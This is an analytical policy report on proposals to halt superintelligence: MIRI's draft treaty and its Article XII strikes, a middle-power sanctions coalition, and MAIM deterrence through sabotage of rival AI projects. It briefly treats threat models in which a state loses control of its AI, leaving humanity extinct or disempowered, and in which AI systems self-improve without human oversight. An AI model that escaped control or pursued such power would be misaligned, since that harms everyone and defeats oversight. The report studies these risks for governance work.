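Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked for superintelligence. They leave the details open. Finke considers such a test more accurate than a fixed date but harder to apply, because governments could disagree about the evidence and about which risks mattered. Counting AI accidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause accidents deliberately. A decade without accidents while models were restricted would also be only weak evidence that unrestricted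 models were safe.

He recommends a first term of five years, in which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let the treaty end. This would make the treaty easier to join, but a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposal and wait.

The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind an outsider suddenly building a large data centre, which has been done in about four months. MIRI's draft has no end date and requires a year's notice. During that year the departing state must hand over or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

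In effect, a state that left the treaty would have to give up its AI industry. A small country might comply. If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal and kept its chips, the other members would have to choose between sanctions and an attack on a nuclear power. As a remedy, the paper mentions that the two countries could agree in advance on switches that would let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, though few defence ministries would welcome them.

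### What non-members owe

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not joined it, unless that state consents. That state must accept any obligation in writing. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it when they tested nuclear weapons after it took effect.

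If Brazil stayed out of MIRI's agreement, a Brazilian company could train a model with 10^25 operations without Brazil breaking any promise. A treaty rule can eventually bind outsiders as customary law, but only if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that objects consistently while the custom is forming can usually stay exempt. The UN Security Council could also bind Brazil, as it can any UN member.

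Members could still put economic pressure on countries that stay out. Under the draft, they would by default refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell non-members other chips made to a 28-nanometre standard or better, which includes chips used in many ordinary products. As with the American export controls, a refusal to sell is probably not unlawful intervention, though it may breach trade agreements. Brazil would have a stronger complaint if members cut off chips for phones and cars until it signed, because they would be coercing it over a decision it is free to make.

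Member states could not recruit others by threatening to bomb them, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty is void if a state was brought into it by an unlawful threat or use of force.

### What Article XII allows

Article XII of the draft lets members take "Protective Actions" to prevent superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

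Any member may act alone, without a Council vote, against another member, a non-member or a private group. A state that has left the agreement can still be a target.

The acting state needs "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends, activities aimed at superintelligence that violate the draft's rules. No independent body has to examine this evidence before the state acts. The draft treats unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a member would not have to show that the target was close to succeeding. A Brazilian run of 2 × 10^24 operations, smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, would be enough.

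Several limits apply to the action itself:

- It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first.
- The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping.
- It may not use the action to annex territory, change a government or take resources.
- It must stop once the danger has passed.

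Civilians get weaker protection than these rules suggest. A member must reduce harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

The Council reviews each action afterwards and may respond if it was unjustified. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. Other members promise not to retaliate for a measured action that meets the article's requirements.

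Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar treaties often do. They prefer to write it down because a clear threat deters better and because written rules can restrain the states that act. States might well attack anyway if they feared extinction, and it is better that they have to explain why. The danger is that a state with other motives could use the treaty to justify an attack, and its allies would already have promised not to object.

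### Whether such an attack could be lawful

The draft bases Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right requires an armed attack that has begun or is at least imminent, but the draft applies the word "imminently" to the start of forbidden AI development. A training run can be imminent while any attack on another country is years away or will never happen.

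The low training limit makes this problem worse. The drafters say 10^24 operations leaves a margin of safety below the level they expect to be dangerous. A government could hardly argue that it had to bomb a data centre to survive when the model inside was weaker than ones the treaty lets people keep using. It would have a more serious case with strong evidence that a system nearing completion would attack it and that the host state would not intervene, but Article XII covers far more than that situation.

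The members' treaty cannot by itself make an attack on Brazil lawful. Brazil has not consented to one, and under Article 103 of the Charter, the members' duty not to use force prevails over any treaty they make among themselves. An attack on a non-member would therefore need Security Council authorization or a genuine case of self-defence. American and Chinese support would remove two of the five possible vetoes, but any of the other three permanent members could still block a resolution.

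A state acting against another member could argue that the target agreed to Article XII when it joined. Consent can make foreign military action on a state's territory lawful, and states have sometimes given it in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention. The argument is weaker still after a state has left the treaty, because consent given in a treaty normally ends with membership.

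Membership matters more clearly for measures short of force. If China, as a member, broke the treaty by training above the limit, the United States could respond with countermeasures, perhaps including a cyber operation that slowed the training run without amounting to force. Brazil, as a non-member, would not be bound by the limit, so the same operation against a Brazilian laboratory would lack that justification unless Brazil had breached another duty, such as the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm.

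Article XII could endanger the rest of the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not agree to set it aside. Lawyers widely count the ban on aggression as one. The Convention does not let the parties save the valid articles in such a case, so a critic could argue that permission to bomb non-members voids the compute limits too. Defenders would answer that the article invokes self-defence and should cover only what the UN Charter permits. That reading would probably save the treaty, but Article XII would then give members no new right to attack non-members.

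### Authoritarian misuse

Enforcement would give governments considerable power over people who work on AI, including the power to interview researchers, track their employment and punish them for publishing or teaching forbidden methods. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations in other countries. A repressive government could use these powers against a critic by declaring her software research dangerous.

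Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Scher accepts that some verification methods could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

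Their comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. To anyone else, it weighs a definite increase in state power against a speculative one. The proposed safeguards would also work badly against the two governments that run the Council, because each can block action against itself. Asylum for whistleblowers is a more practical protection because it doesn't require the consent of the government they are accusing.

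### Political will

The authors admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to stop. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, but nobody can test this in advance. They also accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. An American president would have to defend all of this, and the presence of Chinese inspectors in American data centres, to Congress.

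For this reason they propose to begin with less demanding steps, such as hotlines, shared information about large data centres and research into more secure chips. The new incident channel between the United States and China is one such step. But governments can take all of these steps while still racing to build superintelligence.

The authors argue against waiting because delay makes a halt harder. Over time, more countries acquire chips and secret facilities become more likely. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. A later plan builds on this draft but starts with a coalition of middle powers, which would not have to wait for the United States and China to agree.

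## A coalition of middle powers against superpower AI programmes

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Gabriel Alfour and co-authors, is a plan for countries without frontier programmes to push the United States and China into limits that neither wants. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the plan to Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group. No such coalition of middle powers exists. The closest thing to one, the September 2026 leaders' call, imposed no sanctions.

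The plan takes its inspections from Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty and adds a way to press countries to accept them. Scher and colleagues regard the United States and China as essential parties to any halt, but Alfour and his co-authors think other countries can begin without them.

### Why the authors expect middle powers to lose a race

An earlier paper from the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), considers what happens if AI systems take over most AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead could only grow. The paper predicts one of three outcomes: one superpower permanently dominates everyone else; a superpower loses control of its AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power; or a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war. In the first outcome, middle powers keep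 only the independence that the winner allows them. In the other two, they lose along with everyone else.

The obvious alternative is to side with one superpower and hope for a good outcome, a strategy the authors call the "Vassal's Wager". For it to succeed, the patron has to finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. The authors give no probabilities, but all four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If the patron had a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and an 80 per cent chance of meeting each later condition, the chance of a good result would be about one in four (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26).

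The case for a coalition depends heavily on the claim that the leader's advantage can only grow. If followers can copy most of what a leader discovers, as Gan's model of a pause assumes, no one may ever get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is less confident about what would happen if AI progress levelled off, though it warns that even then middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated their economies. A Dutch minister who expects AI to be just another important technology, and who trusts Washington more than these authors do, has little reason to risk a trade war.

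### How the agreement would work

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then they would impose nothing, so the first countries could sign without provoking either superpower. After that, the pressure would rise in stages:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
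2. If a non-member continues dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, members tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. If it crosses further red lines, they move to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence against the research itself, before any attack.

Members would agree in advance on the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one, and would impose the penalties together. A superpower would then know what penalty each step would bring, and no single member would have to decide whether to act.

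The authors expect the coalition to grow because each new member puts the countries outside it at a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join to turn the coalition against the other. China has more reason to do this because it is behind the United States. A coalition of China, the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Taiwan and India would produce about half of the world's output. But China would first have to open its own laboratories to inspection, and many Americans would conclude that the coalition had been a Chinese tool from the start.

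The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for a treaty that grows by restricting trade with outsiders. It banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. But it could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and the United States, a major producer, pressed for the treaty. The middle powers, by contrast, would start without the two countries whose conduct they want to change.

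### What the members could withhold

The threshold measures economic size and population, which are poor guides to power over chips. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan produce roughly 29 per cent of world output but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. They would need India, or several other populous countries, to pass the population test. The EU and India could pass both tests alone, but they would have ASML's lithography machines without Taiwan's factories or South Korea's memory. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold most of the leverage, with about 7 per cent of world output and less than 3 per cent of the population. A threshold based on shares of the chip supply would suit the plan better. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was similarly based on shares of consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

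The timings in this table are rough estimates, based on how quickly factories and developers would use up their stocks:

| Member | What it could withhold | Programmes it would affect | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most manufacturing and packaging of advanced AI chips | Mainly American | Months |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Mainly American | Months |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, parts and servicing | American through new factories; Chinese through existing ones | A year or more for new machines; months for servicing |
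| Japan | Wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, production equipment | American and Chinese | Months |
| European Union | A market of 450 million people | American companies' sales | At once, but only through lost revenue |

Developers would keep the chips they already own after a cut-off. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. Those clusters would keep running, and developers would get more out of them as algorithms improved.

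Two figures from the debate over a treaty give a sense of the delay. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together these give a twelvefold annual gain in effective compute. If a perfect cut-off froze the number of chips, the gain would fall to threefold. After three years, American developers would have made a 27-fold gain, which would normally have taken them:

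ln 27 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.33 years, or about 16 months

Three years of complete isolation would therefore delay them by about 20 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and a frozen supply would slow that work too. It could be shorter, because no cut-off would be perfect. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung has a factory in Texas. Micron, an American company, makes high-bandwidth memory, though much of its production is in Taiwan and Japan.

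A similar calculation for China would mean less, because American, Dutch and Japanese controls already keep the best chips and machines from its developers. The coalition could still hurt China by refusing to service the Dutch machines in Chinese factories or by withholding Japanese chemicals. It would have to cut off supplies to both superpowers at the same time, since hurting only one would help the other win.

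The leverage also shrinks over time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years", and a cut-off would give them a strong reason to hurry. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the leverage may still last as long as the coalition needs it. But a government that thinks it is close to total victory would be the most dangerous target and the least likely to give in. Alfour and his co-authors concede that such a government may put up with complete economic isolation for a while.

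### Punishing members one at a time

The United States can retaliate before the coalition is large enough to protect its members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts a hostile American reaction even to a much milder joint effort. Washington could restrict sales of AI processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its military alliances to discourage participation. Chatham House adds that it could restrict access to the dollar clearing system, which foreign banks need for ordinary international payments.

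The chip supply chain gives the United States further options. The Dutch company ASML builds the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and chip designers almost everywhere depend on American software. If the Netherlands blocked sales of these machines to American factories, the United States could withhold the light sources ASML needs to make them.

Recent trade disputes suggest that governments under such pressure look after themselves. According to *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness, and Deterrence* (Buehrer and Forman, 2026), most countries asked for exemptions when the United States announced tariffs on most of the world in 2025. China was almost alone in retaliating, and its threat to withhold rare earths helped it reach a negotiated settlement. The episode shows that control of a scarce material gives a country leverage over Washington, but also that the countries the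 coalition would need preferred separate deals.

China also punishes countries individually. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese stores owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. No other country retaliated on South Korea's behalf. South Korea kept the system, but in 2017 it assured China that it was not considering hosting more.

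Alfour and his co-authors hope that acting in unison will spread the retaliation across all members. But the superpower chooses whom to punish, and it would sensibly choose the member most likely to give in. When a reader raised this objection, the authors agreed that their first version had not dealt with it. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, and said the coalition would ultimately depend on leaders who truly believed in the danger. Such leaders would be hard to buy off, because they would think that even the best outcome of the race would end their own country's independence.

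Heavy penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would deter countries from joining. Compensation would be more attractive, and the coalition could afford it. If American measures cost South Korea 3 per cent of its GDP, or about $56 billion a year, a coalition of the EU, India and the other five economies could cover the loss with roughly 0.15 per cent of its combined output. Replacing the 28,500 American troops who help defend South Korea from the North would be harder. Taiwan, which holds the most important part of the supply chain, depends even more on American protection.

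European decisions are also slow. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so a superpower could block the later stages by winning over just one of them.

Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what outside pressure on the superpowers would require, and thinks those requirements show that the strategy is not feasible. The strategy offers no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, goes further and says middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment at all. Colby's government benefits if they believe him, but Japan, South Korea and the EU have already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter under which participants cannot also belong to "duplicative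 initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which obtained the draft, could not establish whether Washington would send it.

### Using the same leverage to secure access

Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, would use the chip supply for nearly the opposite purpose. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and wants friendly middle powers to help the United States beat China, in return for guaranteed access to the best models. They would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States shut them out anyway, he thinks they should be ready to supply China with chips and chipmaking equipment instead.

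A finance minister would accept this plan more readily, because it brings in investment and doesn't require giving up foreign AI. The threat to switch sides also has a clearer purpose than a general embargo, since Washington could avoid it by keeping a commercial promise. But the plan would speed up the American programme, and the access it secures would not protect middle powers if that programme went out of control. Davidson would demand a slowdown if the United States seemed about to achieve total dominance, but admits that Washington might refuse.

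Davidson's fallback is a superintelligence built to refuse any order to crush other countries. To verify that, an ally would have to know that no future American government could retrain or replace the system. He compares the problem to predicting "who would win this civil war".

Brookings says that Europe, Japan and South Korea should seek bargaining power without using their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It says they should build enough capacity of their own that no foreign government can cut them off completely, as the United States briefly did with two Anthropic models before lifting the controls. They would concentrate on robotics and on AI for power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price.

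Even this modest plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings thinks the most likely European and national funding sources can provide only tens of billions. Japan's flagship project, Noetra, has attracted 44 investors but plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the United States could still interrupt it. Chatham House describes a cheaper option, in which a country commits itself fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. Alfour and his co-authors would consider this the same strategy they call the Vassal's Wager.

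### Building a joint frontier programme

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their resources and develop advanced AI together. It cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Ben Harack, and Harack argues in a University of Oxford article that such countries could become a strong third voice beside the United States and China.

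A joint programme would give its members a model that neither superpower could withdraw. It would also give them engineers who understood frontier systems and could help check other countries' claims about safety. But it would be difficult to build at a large enough scale. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Brookings reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's plan for up to seven very large AI data centres involves about €30 billion of public and private money.

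Airbus delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003. If a middle-power AI partnership took even a quarter as long to catch up, the race might already be over. The partnership could also make the race worse by adding a third competitor, although one under several governments might accept limits more readily than a company would.

The joint programme and the coalition are hard to combine. A country cannot credibly sanction others for frontier research while it builds a frontier model outside the inspection system. Its partners would also need American processors to build that model.

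### When a collective cut-off becomes coercion

If each member may legally refuse to sell chips to the United States, the members may also refuse together. The main legal risk in the first stage would therefore come from trade agreements, as it does with the American export controls. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties were never challenged at the World Trade Organization, which slightly strengthens the coalition's case, though ozone-depleting chemicals were a much smaller part of world trade than semiconductors are.

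Complete economic isolation is different because members would be threatening to end trade with the United States unless it stopped its research. No treaty currently limits that research, so the United States may decide the matter for itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American embargo on Nicaragua breached a treaty between the two countries but not the customary ban on intervention. The coalition could not safely rely on that ruling, because Nicaragua could still trade with other countries, while the coalition aims to leave its target with no trading partners.

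Some lawyers judge coercion by whether the pressure leaves the target a real choice. By that test, the superpowers would be the hardest countries to coerce, because they have huge domestic markets and can build much of what they would lose. A small non-member would have a stronger complaint. If Kenya lost access to AI hardware only because it had not signed the treaty, the members would be pressing it to join even though it had no frontier programme to stop. They could reduce this problem by exempting countries that do not train large models.

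### Countermeasures before any harm

Most of the penalties that the proposal calls "countermeasures" would not qualify as countermeasures in the legal sense, because a country cannot breach red lines it never accepted.

Members might instead argue that the United States had failed in its duty to prevent serious harm abroad. A state can violate parts of that duty before any harm occurs. In *Pulp Mills* (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010), the International Court of Justice said that general international law may require a state to assess a project that risks significant cross-border harm. A government that let a company train a dangerous model without any assessment could have broken such a rule as soon as training began.

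Even then, it is unsettled whether countries that had not been injured could take countermeasures. If the duty were owed to every state, they could at least demand that the breach stop. Any response would also have to be proportionate, and the lack of a risk assessment would hardly justify a worldwide embargo. The United States could end the breach by carrying out a proper assessment and then continue training.

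A state can plead necessity even if no other state has broken an obligation first. The plea can excuse a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that the breach does not seriously impair another state's essential interest. In 1997, the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's use of this argument to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it rejected the plea because the dangers Hungary described were too uncertain. Experts disagree far more about superintelligence than they did about the dam, so the coalition's plea would probably fail for the same reason.

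Like Article XII of MIRI's draft, a declaration that dangerous research is equivalent to an armed attack would give members no new right to use force against outsiders. But members could agree to penalties among themselves. A member that left the embargo under American pressure would have broken its promise, so the others would have a much better legal case for punishing it than for punishing the United States.

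## Proposals to deter rival AI projects by sabotage

The United States and China could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that such threats are likely and could keep the peace. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They predict that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if they think it endangers their survival, and they want governments to make that response so predictable that nobody starts such a project.

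### Why a rival's superintelligence would threaten every state

If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including the state's allies. If the state keeps control, it could invent weapons faster than anyone else can counter them, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and promises would not reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American assurances of peaceful use.

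These proposals aim mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. If automated researchers did a decade's work in a year, a country's six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), who write for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they note that China was only about six months behind, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence brings world domination. But MAIM depends on what China's leaders fear, and they might not want to stake their survival on an optimistic forecast.

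### The ladder from spying to physical attack

MAIM sorts hostile acts into steps of increasing severity:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly degrade its training runs.
3. A state openly attacks its data centres, or the power they need, by cyber means.
4. A state physically attacks the same facilities.
5. A state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

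Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell one another which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that only a violent attack could succeed. Later they would add inspections, so that they did not have to rely on spies alone.

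Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### When sabotage is worth the risk

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the usual calculation for a nuclear standoff. A first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons. The attacker gains V if it succeeds, suffers retaliation D if it fails, and pays I for the attack in either case. Striking is worthwhile only if:

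πV > (1 − π)D + I

If a nuclear first strike has a 0.1 chance (π) of preventing retaliation, it is worthwhile only if the value of success (V) is more than nine times the damage from retaliation (D). Submarines and hidden missiles keep π very low, so nobody strikes. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no such safeguard, because the loser could not retaliate once the winner had finished. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to create a deterrent threat earlier, while the loser can still act.

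The formula needs changing for sabotage. Wrecking a training run leaves the rival's missiles and hackers untouched, so it can retaliate even if the sabotage works. State A gains on average from sabotaging state B's project if:

p × s × H > r × R + (1 − s) × F

Here p is the chance that B is close to a dangerous superintelligence, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and H is the harm to A if nobody prevents it. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation, R is the harm it would cause, and F is what A loses if the sabotage fails, for instance because B discovers A's agents.

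In an invented example, H is 1,000, s is 0.4, r is 0.3, R is 400 and F is 50. The expected loss from sabotage is 0.3 × 400 + 0.6 × 50 = 150. The expected harm averted is 0.4 × 1,000 × p = 400p, which exceeds the expected loss when p is above 37.5 per cent.

| A's estimate of p | Expected harm averted | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 150 | Leave B alone |
| 40% | 160 | 150 | Sabotage, narrowly |
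| 60% | 240 | 150 | Sabotage |

Suppose one of A's intelligence agencies puts p at 20 per cent and another at 60. If A's president trusts them equally, the average is 40 per cent and A sabotages the project. If she trusts the sceptical agency twice as much, the average is 33 per cent and A does nothing. A's decision can therefore change with her trust in the agencies, even if B's project stays the same. At 40 per cent, A would also expect to be attacking a harmless project six times out of ten. These percentages express subjective confidence, not measured frequencies. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, makes this point about estimates of AI catastrophe, since there are no past cases to count.

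Waiting may be better than either choice. Suppose three more months of spying would show for certain whether B is close, but B's defences would improve in that time and reduce s to 0.3. If B proves to be close, A gains 300 from sabotage and loses 155, a net gain of 145. There is a 40 per cent chance of that, so waiting is worth 58 on average, compared with 10 for acting now. Waiting is no longer better if A thinks its chance of still being in time is below about 17 per cent. When A is uncertain, it therefore does better to wait if it expects to learn more soon, and to attack early if it expects to learn nothing or to learn it too late.

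The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is weaker from the perspective of the state threatened with sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues observe in a RAND critique, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that stopping voluntarily would leave that state about as badly off as being sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. It might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still helps, because the state must spend money on defences instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to others. This supports the claim that the threat would slow the programme, but not that it would deter the state from pursuing it.

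### What Stuxnet damaged and how long it delayed Iran

The value of s matters, and the best-documented evidence about it comes from the Stuxnet malware. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after it had damaged machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while hiding the fault from the operators. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged responsibility.

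The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, when the site had roughly 9,000. This is consistent with MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which David Abecassis says Stuxnet probably affected 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

The delay is much more disputed. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more sceptical, because Iran replaced the broken machines and produced more enriched uranium per month in 2010 than in 2009. Iran might have expanded faster without the sabotage, but nobody can check this. The malware also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. Many analysts saw cyberattacks on dozens of American financial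 institutions between 2011 and 2013 as retaliation, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over those attacks.

Developers may be able to recover from similar attacks even faster. Abecassis notes that they track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. He also reports that players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in tabletop exercises, but that he had not seen even unrestricted attacks halt AI development. Such exercises mostly show what participants believe, though these players had a strong incentive to find an attack that worked.

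Even so, a delay as long as the one claimed by the American officials would matter far more in AI than it did in enrichment. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so China could take the lead if it stopped American developers for a year and a half.

### Whether a state could see what its rival is doing

Wildeford and Delaney worry that developers could hide projects underground or spread training over many sites. Visible projects are also hard to judge, because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and users often find ways to make a model more capable after training. A foreign intelligence service has to make the same prediction from stolen documents. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND and one of Rehman's co-authors, doubts that such intelligence could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.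 He raised this objection in their earlier critique and repeats it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frontier data centres are easy to detect because they are huge and hot, that lax security leaves most laboratories open to spying, and that MAIM would gradually add inspections and checks on chip locations. They are right that a state with no doctrine might also attack out of ignorance. But a doctrine under which sabotage is a normal response to suspicion should make governments readier to attack on weak evidence.

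MIRI's essay also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, yet a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spies could provide that information at first, if security stays poor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security must be good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. A company cannot easily leave itself open to the Chinese state while keeping everyone else out.

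### Where to draw a red line

A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas a developer can hand over research to its AI systems gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", because no single step seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that developers often improve general abilities, so a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. A ban on dangerous progress would therefore also stop a lot of useful progress.

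Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human help is a usable red line. They add that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. If two governments still misunderstand each other, one can use a minor act of sabotage to show that it has lost patience.

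The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a power grid failure is obvious but an outsider cannot see how much of a laboratory's research people still do. A developer could also keep a few humans involved and say that its research was not fully autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest point is that vague threats can make a government cautious. Such threats are less useful when a government is willing to be cautious but does not know what to avoid.

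Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can count. MIRI's draft treaty takes a similar approach, and both would require governments to give up some safe uses of advanced AI.

### Too fast to stop, or too gradual to notice

MIRI and Mazarr make opposite criticisms about the speed of AI progress. MIRI's Abecassis thinks recursive self-improvement could happen so quickly that a rival would have no time to identify it and respond. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small improvements, unevenly across fields, so no country would gain total power at a single moment. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to make the resulting weapons.

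Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that if it turned out to be faster, inspections would let states move to an earlier red line. Their essay predates Mazarr's and doesn't answer it directly, but its logic suggests that a gradual transition without large gaps would give rivals little reason for sabotage, leaving less for MAIM to deter.

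MAIM therefore works best when AI development is slow enough for a rival to notice and fast enough to frighten it. It is least useful when development is very fast, which is the case its supporters fear most. In the example above, a president who thinks next month will be too late attacks this month, on whatever evidence she has.

### The danger of escalation

Sabotage also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy as a sign that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a severe cyberattack. China might decide that a probable war was more dangerous than a possible American superintelligence. Its threats of sabotage would then be hard to believe, and the American laboratories would continue their work.

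Mazarr thinks the attempt to make such threats believable would be worse. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what he and his RAND colleagues call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that feared an attack would also want to build superintelligence first, since that might protect it.

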